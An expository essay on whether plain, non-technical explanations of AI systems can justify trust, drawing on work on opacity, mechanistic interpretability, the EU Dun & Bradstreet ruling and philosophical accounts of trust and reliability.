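# Can plain, non-technical explanations of AI systems justify trusting them?

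## What a plain explanation of an AI system is, and why trust is asked of it

Artificial intelligence systems help banks assess loans, employers sort applicants and doctors read scans. Most people who use these systems or are affected by their outputs will never study how they work. They get a sentence or two in ordinary words from a company's help page, a news report or a friend. A *lay explanation* is an account of this kind, meant for non-specialists, of how a system works overall and what it can and cannot do. A *technical explanation* covers the same system in the vocabulary of those who build or study it.

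Lay explanations of AI systems are often very short. People say a picture-sorting program "was trained on labelled photographs and finds look-alikes", which explains where its ability comes from and roughly what it does with a new picture. "It predicts the next word" names the operation that the model inside a chatbot repeats to produce a reply. "It tries to be helpful" describes a chatbot by a goal, as one would describe a person.

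Suppose a woman with no technical training notices a dark mole on her forearm. She photographs it with a phone app that assesses skin lesions, and a few seconds later the app displays "No sign of concern". A link below the message, "How does this work?", leads to a one-sentence explanation that the app was trained on labelled photographs of skin lesions and finds similar ones. She now has to decide, partly on the basis of that explanation, whether to see a doctor.

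### What a trained model is

In conventional software, a programmer writes the rules. For moles, one rule could be to flag anything wider than six millimetres with a ragged edge. The makers of the app instead collected photographs, each labelled "malignant" or "benign", and ran a procedure that fits a mathematical function to those examples. This fitting is called *training*, and the resulting function is the *model*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI and its risks, makes the same distinction between hand-written instructions and learning from data.

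The function is usually a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations whose design is loosely based on nerve cells. A single "neuron" takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a *weight*, adds the results and a constant (the *bias*), and passes the sum through a threshold function. If the inputs are 0.8 and 0.2, the weights 0.5 and −1, and the bias 0.1, the sum is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3. A common threshold function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so this neuron passes on 0.3. The photograph enters the network as numbers for the colour of each dot, successive layers of neurons do this arithmetic, and the network produces one number between 0 (benign) and 1 (malignant). People choose the network's layout, and training sets the weights and biases, which are called the model's *parameters*.

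Stein and Raidl (2026) describe the steps of training in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*. The weights start at some initial values. The network produces an output for a training photograph, and a *loss function* measures how far that output is from the label. Under one common choice, the squared loss, an output of 0.3 for a malignant mole (label 1) gives a loss of (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, while an output of 0.4 would have given 0.36. The learning algorithm repeatedly shifts the weights a little in whatever direction lowers the average loss. The developers then run the network on a test set of photographs that were not used in training. They accept the network if it does well there, and otherwise change the settings and train again.

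The developers accept the network because of its score on the test photographs, and nobody has to know what a particular weight is for. The finished network runs each new photograph through arithmetic that was shaped by the old ones. It doesn't look through the old photographs again, so "finds look-alikes" is already a simplification.

The app is also more than its model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates models from systems, and gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Suppose the skin app's model gave the woman's mole a score of 0.3, and someone at the company had decided that the app would show "No sign of concern" for every score below 0.35. That decision isn't in the model's weights, but the company could state it in one plain sentence, and a patient might well want to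 hear it.

### Why its makers cannot read it

Suppose the app's network has twenty million parameters. Its makers can print them all, change any one of them and watch how the output moves. But they cannot tell from the numbers whether the network responds to the ragged edge of a mole, to its colour, or to a ruler that lay beside the suspicious moles when doctors photographed them. *Opacity* means that people cannot follow how a system works even when they can see every number in it.

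*Why and How Should We Explain AI?* (Buijsman, 2023) gives two reasons why a model's calculations don't explain its output. There are far too many to follow, in models with up to a trillion parameters, and they have no easily understandable meaning. The lack of meaning is the worse problem, because even someone with the patience to work through all twenty million multiplications would only get the score of 0.3, which she already had, and still have no idea why it was not 0.8.

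People also call a system opaque when its owner keeps it secret, or when the person looking at it lacks the training to follow it. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) draws on Jenna Burrell's work to distinguish these two kinds of opacity from the kind that engineers face too. Opacity can therefore differ from person to person, which is why *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) calls some of it "perspectival". The patient faces every kind at once. The company could end the secrecy by publishing, and a good course would give the patient the technical training, but neither would provide the understanding that the engineers themselves lack.

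Training is hard to follow, as is the network it produces. Stein and Raidl point out that even designers with full access to the learning process may not understand how the network learns, and they trace this to features that training shares with complex systems in nature. One is sensitivity to the starting point. Small differences in a network's initial weights can grow into large ones, just as a tiny difference in where a ball sits on the ridge of a roof can determine which side it rolls down. Feedback within the optimisation and sensitivity to the training data add to the difficulty. Because learning depends on these features, they conclude that some of the opacity may be impossible to remove.

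Experts may therefore have no full account for a lay explanation to summarize. The patient most wants to know what in the picture the score depended on, and experts may know only part of the answer or none of it. When an expert tells her "it finds look-alikes," he may not be simplifying something he understands in detail.

Developers can still tell people useful things about a system. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) calls the obstacle exaggerated because disclosing a system's objectives or its training data already allows meaningful scrutiny. The skin app's makers, for example, know which photographs they used, who labelled them, whether they counted a missed cancer as worse than a false alarm, and how the model did on the test set. They can explain all of this in ordinary words without decoding any of the model's weights.

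### The whole system and the single decision

The woman with the mole might ask why the app passed her mole, and the answer would be a decision-level explanation. She might also ask how the app judges moles in general and when it goes wrong, which would call for a system-level explanation. Lay explanations, as defined above, are system-level.

Much of the research concerns explanations of individual decisions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), an influential review that drew on over 250 social science publications, concentrates on "everyday" explanations of why a particular thing happened. Miller chose this focus because, he argues, users lose trust when they cannot make sense of behaviour they have observed, and seldom because they lack a general theory of the system. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) wanted explanations of both individual decisions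 and the system as a whole. According to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019), a system should be able to explain its rationale, characterise its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. The paper's scheme for testing users lists understanding of individual decisions separately from understanding of the overall model, so results about one do not carry over to the other without further argument.

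A decision-level explanation can be in plain words. A bank may tell a rejected applicant that her debts are too high for her income. How much she can do with this is disputed. The philosopher Scott Robbins holds that an applicant without financial knowledge cannot judge whether the ratio was a fair ground for refusal. Cheon replies that needing background knowledge as well does not make the explanation unnecessary. The bank's explanation is at least about her case, whereas "It was trained on labelled photographs" is true whether the skin app is right or wrong, so it cannot show the patient whether today's verdict is correct.

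A system-level explanation can still help someone judge a single verdict if it gives information about that kind of case. If a patient with dark skin also read on the help page that nearly all the training photographs showed pale skin, she would have a reason to discount the message on her screen, even though nobody had explained that message to her.

### How explanation came to be expected to produce trust

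The earliest AI systems reasoned in explicit logical steps and could print a trace of them. Gunning and Aha recall that even then, a summary of the inner workings often didn't give users the understanding they needed. When machine learning replaced hand-written rules, the trace disappeared, and the systems that performed best tended to be the hardest to explain. Engineers and funders worried that people would refuse to use them. The field of explainable AI, or XAI, grew up in response. Miller describes its "running hypothesis" that if developers build more transparent systems, users will be better equipped to understand them and will therefore trust them.

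DARPA funded a research programme on the idea, which it formulated in 2015 and ran from 2017 to 2021. Gunning and Aha describe the aim as users who "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" their AI partners, and a diagram of the intended result shows a user who can say "I know when to trust you". The later retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*, leaves out "appropriately" and gives the goal as enabling users to "better understand, trust, and effectively manage" such systems. On that wording, more trust looks like success whether or not the system deserves it.

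Companies and public bodies also called for explainable AI, though trust was not their only aim. Cheon recounts the main steps. In 2016 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for machines that are intelligible as well as intelligent. Many lawyers and researchers read a "right to explanation" into the European Union's data protection law. In 2018 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues grouped these demands under the term *explicability*, which covers both "How does it work?" and "Who is responsible for the way it works?" A lay explanation usually addresses only the first question. The patient's help page, for example, leaves out who is responsible for a missed melanoma.

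The public seems to want such explanations. In a survey presented in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), most participants considered it important for someone to explain how the algorithms in AI-based systems work. But wanting an explanation is no evidence that it works, and the people who design explanations may be poorly placed to judge. Miller warns that experts in decision-making models are the wrong judges of what helps lay users, and *Trust in Transparency* (2025) criticizes explainable-AI researchers for designing most of their techniques for one another.

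Doubts about the hypothesis itself have also grown. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) finds that the earlier literature consistently assumes explanation comes before trust. It suggests that the order may sometimes be reversed, because people may have to trust AI when explanation is so difficult. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a critical review, objects that an explanation that reveals a system's errors ought to *lower* trust, and that some people trust a system merely because they have the illusion of an explanation.

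### Raising trust and deserving it

Two companies could train skin apps on labelled photographs and truthfully explain this in the same sentence on their help pages. On test photographs, one app might catch 95 of every 100 melanomas and the other 60. If the explanation made patients more confident, it would do so for both apps, and patients of the worse one would be harmed by relying on it.

Cheon puts the distinction in terms of trust and trustworthiness. Trust is something the patient does or feels. Trustworthiness belongs to what she trusts, and either can exist without the other. A company has commercial reasons to increase trust, but in Cheon's view no moral duty to explain follows from that. What could ground such a duty is the aim of making people's trust warranted. (Most philosophers add that trust is more than reliance, which is simply acting on an output, though they disagree about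 what the extra ingredient is.)

*Overtrust* is more trust than a system's performance supports. For example, a patient with dark skin reads "No sign of concern" and cancels her appointment, but she has a melanoma of a type that was rare in the model's training data. *Undertrust* is less trust than the performance supports, as when a man ignores a correct warning because "it only compares pictures". Trust is *calibrated* when it rises and falls with the system's actual performance. Designers of AI products have adopted calibrated trust as an aim, and *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends explanations that help users know when to trust a prediction and when to apply their own judgement. By that standard, a lay explanation that makes a patient less willing to act on the app's result can be a very good one.

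How much an explanation can achieve depends on who hears it. Cheon distinguishes the people who use an algorithm to make decisions from the people those decisions affect, typically a doctor and her patient. A patient using a phone app is both, and she has no professional to interpret the score for her. It also depends on what she is asked to trust, which might be this one verdict, the app in general, or the company that set the cut-off at 0.35. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that patients take medicines without knowing how they work because they rely on medical expertise. Similarly, a published error rate or a dermatologist's opinion might give the app's user better grounds for trust than any account of its training, plain or technical. The question is therefore whether a lay explanation can justify trust, for whom, in what, and compared with what.

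## How plain and technical explanations differ

An explanation's level and how technical it is vary separately, although people often treat "high-level" and "non-technical" as the same thing. The level depends on what the explanation is about, which may be the whole system or some part inside it. How technical it is depends on its vocabulary and on what a reader must already know to follow it.

Suppose the makers of the skin app report a sensitivity of 0.95 at a threshold of 0.35. Few patients could understand this figure, even though it describes the whole app and not the inside of the network. Sensitivity is the share of actual melanomas that the app flags, so the makers could also say that the app flagged 95 of every 100 melanomas.

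Claims about internal parts can also be plain or technical. In work published in 2021, Chris Olah and colleagues traced how InceptionV1, a neural network that sorts pictures, detects curves. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes what they found: "Gabor filters", which respond to short edges at a particular angle, and neurons in later layers that build lines and then curves out of them. The table gives both claims in plain and technical terms.

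| | In plain words | In technical vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| **About the whole system** | On its makers' test photographs, the app flagged 95 of every 100 melanomas. | Sensitivity on the held-out test set is 0.95 at a threshold of 0.35. |
| **About a part inside it** | Some parts of the network pick out short edges, and later parts join these into lines and curves. | Gabor filters feed line detectors, whose outputs the curve detectors in layer 3b combine. |

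Putting a claim in plain words does not add information that the claim lacks. Whether a patient reads the app's sensitivity as "0.95" or "95 of every 100", she also needs to know how often it raises false alarms, because an app that flagged every mole would have perfect sensitivity. Similarly, the plain sentence about edges and curves could be part of a lay explanation of InceptionV1, but it is incomplete because it leaves out how the network gets from curves to "dog" or "teapot".

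### Schemes that sort explanations by level

Philosophers and scientists sort explanations by level in several ways, none of which depends on vocabulary. Daniel Dennett sorts them by the stance people take when they predict what a thing will do. *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the stances with an alarm clock. From the physical stance, which the paper calls "mechanical", the clock buzzes because a circuit between the power source and the buzzer closed. From the design stance, it buzzes because its function is to wake its owner at the set time. From the intentional stance, which brings in desires, it buzzes because its owner wants enough time before leaving for work.

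The desire in this example belongs to the owner, but Dennett was mainly interested in ascribing beliefs and goals to the thing whose behaviour one wants to predict, as people do when they say that a chatbot tries to be helpful. Explanations of AI systems can ascribe goals to the software or to the people behind it, and the difference matters. "The app is trying not to miss a cancer" ascribes a goal to software, and people disagree about whether that can be a good explanation. "The company set the cut-off to worry fewer users" ascribes a goal to people, and a patient could ask the company whether it is true.

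The vision researcher David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain any system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why. The algorithmic level covers the steps it takes and how it represents information, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Carlos Zednik applies these levels to AI by asking which questions different stakeholders have. A patient who wants to know what the app's score means, and why a ragged edge should count against a mole, has a question at the computational level. An engineer repairing a fault needs to know which steps produced it and where in the network to intervene.

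The patient wants a different explanation from the engineer's, not a simplified version of it. Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, draws on Zednik and others to argue that understanding an opaque system often has little to do with its parameter values. It can mean grasping the patterns in the world that the system has picked up. For example, melanomas tend to have ragged edges, which a dermatologist can explain without having seen the network.

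Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency, each a kind of knowledge about a program. *Functional* transparency is knowledge of the rules by which the whole program works (Rabiza calls this "algorithmic transparency"). *Structural* transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out those rules, including its parts and how they connect. *Run* transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular machine with particular data. Suppose the woman's phone had compressed her photograph until the edge of the mole blurred. "Your picture was too blurred to judge" would be a plain explanation, even though it gives a detail of a single run and not a high-level description of the program. It would also help her more than a correct outline of the whole app.

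Creel doubted that a map of the parts would help people much in understanding neural networks, whose working units are tiny, simple and extremely numerous. Rabiza replies that researchers have since found larger units that people can understand, such as a group of neurons that detects curves. He concedes that knowing the parts does not guarantee knowing the rules that govern the whole, or what happens in a particular run.

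### From single decisions to the whole network

Kästner and Crook think that the field of explainable AI has neglected AI systems as a whole. They describe its approach as a "divide-and-conquer" strategy, in which researchers develop many separate methods, identify situations that call for explanation, and match methods to situations. One of the best-known methods, LIME, fits a simple formula around a single decision to show which features of the input most influenced it. Counterfactual methods work out which changes to a rejected loan applicant's data would have led to approval. Kästner and Crook accept that these methods are useful, and mention evidence that LIME helps people judge which of two classifiers is better.

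They object that neither method shows how the network turns inputs into outputs, so neither lets anyone predict what the system will do in an untried situation. Their example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. If someone sticks a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP may classify the apple as a phone. A decision-level method can highlight the label as the part of the picture that mattered, but it does not explain why CLIP based its classification on the word rather than the fruit.

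Researchers who studied the inside of CLIP found neurons that respond both to images and to written text. This finding made it easy to explain why a written label had caused CLIP to make a mistake, and to predict that other labels would cause similar mistakes. Kästner and Crook imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness. They argue that testing alone will not rule out the weakness, because there are far too many possible pictures to test.

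The example supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. Anyone who thought to put a written label on an apple could have found the weakness without examining the network's internals. But someone has to think of that test, and finding a neuron that responds to both pictures and words gives them a good reason to try it.

Kästner and Crook think that explaining more single decisions would not add up to an account of the whole model, and that most methods the field calls "global" would not provide one either. A partial dependence plot, for instance, shows how a model's output tends to change as one input feature changes. It describes the whole model but doesn't show how the model is organised. Kästner and Crook want a mechanistic explanation, which is an account of a trained network's working parts, what each does, and how together they produce the network's behaviour. The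 research that looks for such explanations is called *mechanistic interpretability*.

They advise studying a large network as biologists study an organism. Researchers break its behaviour down into smaller tasks (decomposition), find the parts that perform them (localisation) and, where they can, rebuild the mechanism to check their account (recomposition). Olah's team did all three for curves. They generated the images that most strongly activated individual neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, then used those images to label the neurons and group them into families. They then traced the curve detectors' connections back to the input, layer by layer.

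The neurons might still have been detecting a few particular curved objects, not curves in general. The team tested them on artificial images, and they responded to curves regardless of colour or filling. One member of the team then set the weights of a curve-detecting network by hand, following the team's explanation, and its responses closely resembled those of the original. The curve circuit has about 50,000 parameters, and the team reported that one could describe its algorithm "in just a few English sentences".

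InceptionV1 has between five and six million parameters, according to Rabiza, so the circuit contains about one per cent of them. Olah's team explained that part of the network very well. The claim that researchers can do the same for whole systems, including language models many thousands of times larger, is still unproven. Kästner and Crook defend it by pointing out that the same patterns recur throughout a network, that software can do some of the work, and that nobody needs to account for every parameter. They also argue that researchers have an easier task than neuroscientists because they can inspect every connection and run any experiment.

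Rabiza is more cautious. In a complex network, each part's behaviour may depend so heavily on many others that taking the network apart explains little, and researchers may be able to explain only small, local mechanisms. Kästner and Crook themselves expect the work to be slow and expensive, and perhaps worth doing only where a failure would cause serious harm. They do not claim that it will predict everything a system does in use.

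### What a lay explanation can borrow

A patient can use advice based on a circuit diagram without having to read the diagram. Suppose researchers found that part of the skin app's network did respond to the rulers in the training photographs. The help page could then include this advice: "Keep rulers out of the picture, because the app may treat them as a sign of cancer." Nobody could have derived this from the explanation "it finds look-alikes". The advice lets the patient predict and avoid one kind of mistake.

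The help page can leave out the layers, the families of neurons and the connection weights without disadvantaging her. But it will probably also leave out the evidence, such as the artificial images and the network with hand-set weights. Without the evidence, she cannot tell a well-tested finding from a guess and has to take someone's word for it. Kästner and Crook note that lay people's trust in technology often rests on a belief that someone understands it deeply. A plain report of a mechanistic finding may encourage that belief even if the researchers understand only a small part of the system.

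For that reason a lay explanation should keep the scope of the finding. Someone who reads only that a network "joins short edges into curves" may take this for the story of how it recognises a dog. Half a sentence would prevent the mistake, for example "researchers have worked out how it detects curves, but not how most of the rest works". (How much an account can leave out or falsify and still give understanding is the problem of idealization.)

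Researchers can measure how much information a short description of a model's internal part carries. In a 2023 study that Rabiza describes, researchers at Anthropic decomposed a layer of 512 neurons in a small language model into more than 4,000 "features", patterns of activity that correspond to such things as legal language or Hebrew text. A language model wrote a short description of each feature, and another model used the description to predict when the feature would be active. Descriptions of features led to more accurate predictions than descriptions of single neurons. The test is a good check on whether a description matches the mechanism, but it does not measure whether a patient would understand the description.

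Some findings may be impossible to explain in plain language. Rabiza warns that networks often rely on subtle statistical features for which people have no concept. Mechanistic work improves our ability to study how a system maps inputs to outputs, but in his view it does not necessarily help people make sense of those outputs through familiar words or images. For lay users, he recommends simplified, high-level descriptions of mechanisms, and he calls for more studies of how different audiences understand them.

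### What affected people ask

Schmude and colleagues reversed the usual procedure and let people ask for the information they wanted. They interviewed 24 people with little or no experience of AI, including jobseekers, job counsellors, retired people, care workers and a doctor. Half considered an algorithm that a company had developed for Austria's public employment service to predict jobseekers' prospects. It never went into live use. The other half considered a wristband that detects falls and monitors older people at home.

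Each participant had to vote on whether the system should be adopted. Before voting, they could question a researcher, who answered aloud, in two 15-minute rounds. In the second round, they also received a list of questions that earlier researchers had compiled from the needs of AI practitioners.

Participants asked 187 questions about the system's specifications, such as its input features, output and errors. Another 89 concerned its use, 69 its context (why anyone wanted it, who was responsible and what the consequences would be) and 43 its data. These totals overstate the demand for technical information, because participants asked many of the questions about specifications, and most of those about data, only after seeing the list. The list's vocabulary also confused one jobseeker, who wondered whether the data the system was "trained" on simply meant its input.

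Participants asked about errors and limitations without prompting, but they asked only seven questions about how reliable the predictions were, all after they had the list. Reliability is one of the most important things to know before trusting a system. A company that answered only the questions its customers thought to ask could therefore satisfy them all without telling them how reliable its system is.

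The questions people asked depended heavily on the system. Of the 31 questions about which features the system took into account, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, while 30 of the 31 questions about how to operate the device concerned the wristband. Participants who saw high risks wanted to know the intentions behind a system, while those who saw low risks asked more about how it worked. The question "Why does the job agency want this?" has no obvious place in either column of the table above, and a plain and complete account of how the algorithm works could still leave it unanswered.

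A short answer about one input could change a participant's view. When one job counsellor asked what the variable "regional labour market" meant, the researcher explained that it indicated how many jobs were available but also stood in for where a person lived. The counsellor called this "quite discriminatory", an objection that did not require knowing the weights or formula.

The researchers also sorted the questions by Dennett's stances and found that participants tended to take the mechanical stance on data and specifications, the design stance on use, and the intentional stance on values and the institution's motives. This sorting required a good deal of interpretation. Someone who asks "What is the sample size of the training data?" wants a number, whereas a participant who said he assumed the sample was "large enough" wanted to know whether it was fit for its purpose. An answer of "40,000"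 would satisfy the first person but wouldn't answer the second person's question.

After the conversations, nine participants were more confident in their vote. Most reported no change in how well they understood the system, and six said they understood it less well. One of the six said that talking about it had made them realise this. Such a drop can be progress, since people may discover gaps they had not noticed. The rise in confidence is harder to interpret, because the researchers found no sign that it depended on understanding and did not test what participants had understood. With 24 people from one region, the results are better evidence of the range of questions people have than of how common each question is.

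### When a formula fails as an explanation

European law now has a test for explanations of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman, "CK", who was refused a mobile phone contract costing ten euros a month based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people in her position to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy excused it from telling her more than it already had.

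The company had given her a plain explanation of sorts, saying that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting" in her score. In 2019 an Austrian federal court held that this did not enable her to understand how the score had come about. A Vienna court that later had to enforce the decision saw clear signs that the information was also wrong. It suggested that her credit standing was very good, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not afford ten euros a month.

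The expert appointed by the Vienna court took a much more technical view of what CK was owed. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check all this, the expert said, the company should also provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year.

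In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person can demand a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. A complex formula alone does not meet this standard, and neither does a detailed description of every step. The court's reasoning matches the two dimensions of the table. The formula fails because of its vocabulary, while a list of every step could use ordinary words and still fail because nobody could find the reasons for the decision in it. The complexity of a system does not release a company from its duty to explain.

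The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. If the score had depended on her address, for example, the company might have told her that she would have passed with an address in another district. She could understand this at once and would have something specific to contest. The court says the main purpose of this right is to enable people to contest decisions, so an explanation can meet the legal requirement without giving anyone a reason to trust the scores.

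The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) is a fairly good plain account of a technical judgment. It includes the point that supplying an algorithm is not enough, but omits the point that describing every step is not enough either. A company that read only the press release might therefore think a complete list of steps would be enough.

The words "actually applied" also require an explanation to be accurate, which no choice of vocabulary can ensure. "Equal weighting" was easy to read, but if the Vienna court was right, it did not describe the assessment that lost CK her contract. She could hardly have learned this from the explanation itself. Where a company claims that the details are secret, the judgment requires it to show them to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. CK may therefore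 have to rely on officials who have seen details withheld from her.

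## When trust in an AI system is justified, and whether that takes an explanation

If CK leaves officials to check her credit assessment, she relies on them but may not trust them. Philosophers disagree about what trust adds to reliance, and the disagreement matters because some kinds of trust seem to need an explanation and others do not.

### Reliance and three kinds of trust

The philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance by whether a failure leaves people feeling betrayed or only disappointed. Someone climbing a ladder relies on it and may be angry if a rung breaks, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the ladder, as one might by a friend who gave away a secret. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) surveys the debate and defines trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". For example, a patient relies on her doctor's training, and trusts him if she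 also expects him to act in her interest.

For C. Thi Nguyen, the extra factor is an *unquestioning attitude*. Someone who trusts in this sense relies on a thing without questioning its reliability. In her first months with the skin app, the woman might show every result to her doctor. If the doctor keeps confirming the results, she may one day read "No sign of concern" and put the phone away without questioning it. She then trusts the app in Nguyen's sense, which doesn't require her to believe that it cares about her.

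Philip Nickel holds that people trust a system when they give it *discretion*, a limited authority to settle something they would otherwise settle themselves. Durán and Pozzi describe a physician who lets a system estimate which patients will need intensive care after surgery. The physician predicts the system will work and also thinks it ought to work as its makers intended. On Nickel's account, the obligation belongs to the makers, not the software, so they have let the physician down if the system fails. Durán and Pozzi wonder whether the physician then trusts the system or only its makers.

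*Interpersonal* trust is more demanding. Someone who trusts a neighbour to feed her cat expects him to do it out of goodwill, or because he feels bound by his promise. An app seems unable to have either motive. Georg Starke and his colleagues still think AI systems have a minimal kind of agency that makes trust in them possible. Durán and Pozzi question whether so little agency is enough to make a system responsible for anything. Joanna Bryson thinks nobody should trust AI, partly because companies could use talk of trust to shift the blame for failures onto their software.

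### Baron's argument that trust can do without explanation

In September 2024 the Australian government published a policy on its own use of AI. The philosopher Sam Baron discusses it in a radio interview, Philosopher's Zone's *AI, reliability and trust* (2025). The policy's authors saw low public trust as a brake on the adoption of AI and recommended making its use explainable to the public. Baron (2025), in *Trust, Explainability and AI*, argues that trust in AI does not depend on this. His argument runs as follows:

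1. Some kinds of trust plausibly do require explainability.
2. Those kinds of trust are not appropriate for AI.
3. The kinds of trust that are appropriate for AI do not require explainability.

He concludes that explainability is not necessary for any trust in AI that matters.

Interpersonal trust is the kind that requires explainability. Baron says in the interview that trusting the neighbour with the cat means understanding why he agreed to help, since the trust would be misplaced if he had agreed only for his own gain. Anyone who expected goodwill from an AI system would likewise need to know how it reached its decisions. But Baron thinks expecting goodwill from today's systems would be a mistake, because they lack the kind of mind needed for goodwill.

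For the remaining, more moderate attitudes, Baron relies on the fact that people can measure a system's accuracy without looking inside it. To find out how often a diagnostic system is right, researchers compare its diagnoses with the diseases patients turn out to have. They can repeat the comparison for patients in America, Australia and Europe.

Baron also imagines a woman who finds an alien device in a field. It is very good at suggesting recipes she likes, and it stays good over a long period of use. Nobody can explain the device, even in principle. Baron thinks she can reasonably rely on it, because its past success is evidence that it will keep working. It is also reasonable for her to stop questioning it, as most people already do with their cars and phones.

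The device's owner tastes every dish, so she learns the same evening whether the device was right, but the woman with the mole may not learn for years that the app missed a melanoma. Even if the app has told her "No sign of concern" many times and nothing has gone wrong, that is weak evidence that it works, because most moles are harmless and an app that passed every mole would give her nearly the same experience. Her grounds for trusting the app have to come from tests that other people ran. Baron's argument allows for such tests, so this does not refute it.

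The argument also leaves room for plain explanations. Baron says only that explainability is not *necessary*, and he accepts that it can make relying on a system easier. He takes explainability to be an account of how a system reaches its outputs, whereas a lay explanation also covers what the system can and cannot do. Trust as discretion needs some of that information, because a patient cannot hold the app to a standard unless she knows what its makers say it is for. If they built it to spot melanoma and it misses a different skin cancer, she needs to have known its purpose beforehand to judge whether it failed or was never meant for the task.

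Ning Fan replied to Baron in the same journal with *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*. Robertson (2025) summarizes the exchange in *AI, Trust and Reliability*. By his account, Baron holds that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning good evidence from past cases, while Fan holds that opacity makes such systems unsuitable objects of trust. Robertson then defends Baron, whose case he considers stronger than Fan allows.

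If Fan is right, a plain explanation cannot justify trust in the skin app, because the network is still opaque to its own engineers after they write the help page. Medicine poses a problem for this view. In *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, Buijsman (2026) recounts Alex John London's point that doctors have often used treatments without a theory of why they worked. If good trials supported those treatments, it would be strange to say that nobody could trust them.

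However, past cases provide a "sound inductive basis" for a conclusion about a new case only if the new case is similar in the ways that matter, and deciding which ways matter takes some knowledge beyond the past results. In medicine, for example, a trial on adults is a poor basis for choosing an infant's dose. Doctors know this because they know something about how drugs and infants' bodies work, even when they cannot explain the particular drug.

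Durán and Pozzi's position is compatible with Baron's, though they do not discuss him. They want researchers to establish that a system is reliable before anyone asks whether morally loaded trust in it is possible. One way to show reliability is transparency, which means revealing how the system works. The other is *computational reliabilism*, which Durán helped to develop. On this view, people are justified in believing a system's outputs if the process behind them gives scientifically valid results more often than not, and they can know that it does without seeing how the system works inside.

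The evidence comes from three sources, which Durán and Pozzi call reliability indicators: technical performance and testing, the use of established science in building the system, and debate among the people who have to accept its results. In their example of debate, BenevolentAI's system picked out the drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers warned that the drug could raise the risk of herpes infections in some patients, and the team that had used the system then advised caution with those patients.

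Durán and Pozzi have two objections to transparency that also count against plain explanations. First, if engineers use a second program to interpret the first, someone has to check the second, perhaps with a third, and so on. Second, a person who learns that a system called a mole a melanoma because it was asymmetrical and wider than six millimetres still does not know whether the classification is correct. Durán and Pozzi admit that their own approach, which bases trust on reliability, has weaknesses. A system that is right most of the time still counts as reliable after it has missed a cancer, and it is unclear whether doctors may then keep using it as before. Where only a few indicators of reliability are available, those few can have too much influence, which they call "the tyranny of the few". A help page that gives a single accuracy figure would be an example.

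Another of Durán and Pozzi's examples supports plain explanation more than they say. Researchers trained a neural network to identify criminals from ID photographs by features such as the curve of the mouth and the distance between the eyes, and reported high accuracy. Durán and Pozzi think that no judge could trust it, however accurate, because sentencing people by their faces would violate their rights. To raise this objection, a person needs to know that the network judges by faces, which one plain sentence can tell them but the accuracy figure alone can't. Buijsman reads computational reliabilism as excluding the network from the start because experts have no reason to think that faces indicate criminality, but the experts would also need to know that it judges by faces.

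### Whether an explanation can justify less checking

*How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (Ferrario and Loi, 2022) treats trust as reliance with little or no monitoring. A physician who trusts a diagnostic system accepts its results without asking colleagues, ordering further tests or looking for errors in the data. Durán and Pozzi doubt that this definition separates trust from reliance, because people rely on many things they never monitor. The definition is still useful in practice because researchers can measure trust defined this way.

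Ferrario and Loi argue that an explanation fosters trust in a way worth wanting only if it justifies the user's belief that the system is trustworthy, and that belief leads the user to check less. The belief must also depend on the system's actual quality. Alon Jacovi and colleagues call trust with this dependence *warranted*, and researchers can test for it by making a system better or worse and seeing whether users' trust rises or falls with it. The case of Zholia Alemi, which Durán and Pozzi mention, shows why this dependence matters. She practised as a psychiatrist in Britain for some 20 years without any medical qualification. Her patients presumably had ordinary grounds for trusting her, such as her hospital post, but they would have trusted her just as much if she had been qualified.

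Ferrario and Loi imagine four physicians to show that what people believe about a system doesn't determine how much they check it, or vice versa. The first has used the system many times, knows its typical errors and has discussed its logic with the engineers, so he rarely checks it and has good reason not to. The second is more careful, and thinks well of the system only when it is supervised, so he keeps checking. The third has stopped checking because other doctors praised the system or because it is pleasant to use. The fourth has never worked with the system and checks everything. A study that only counted checks would group the third physician with the first, although only the first physician's trust is justified.

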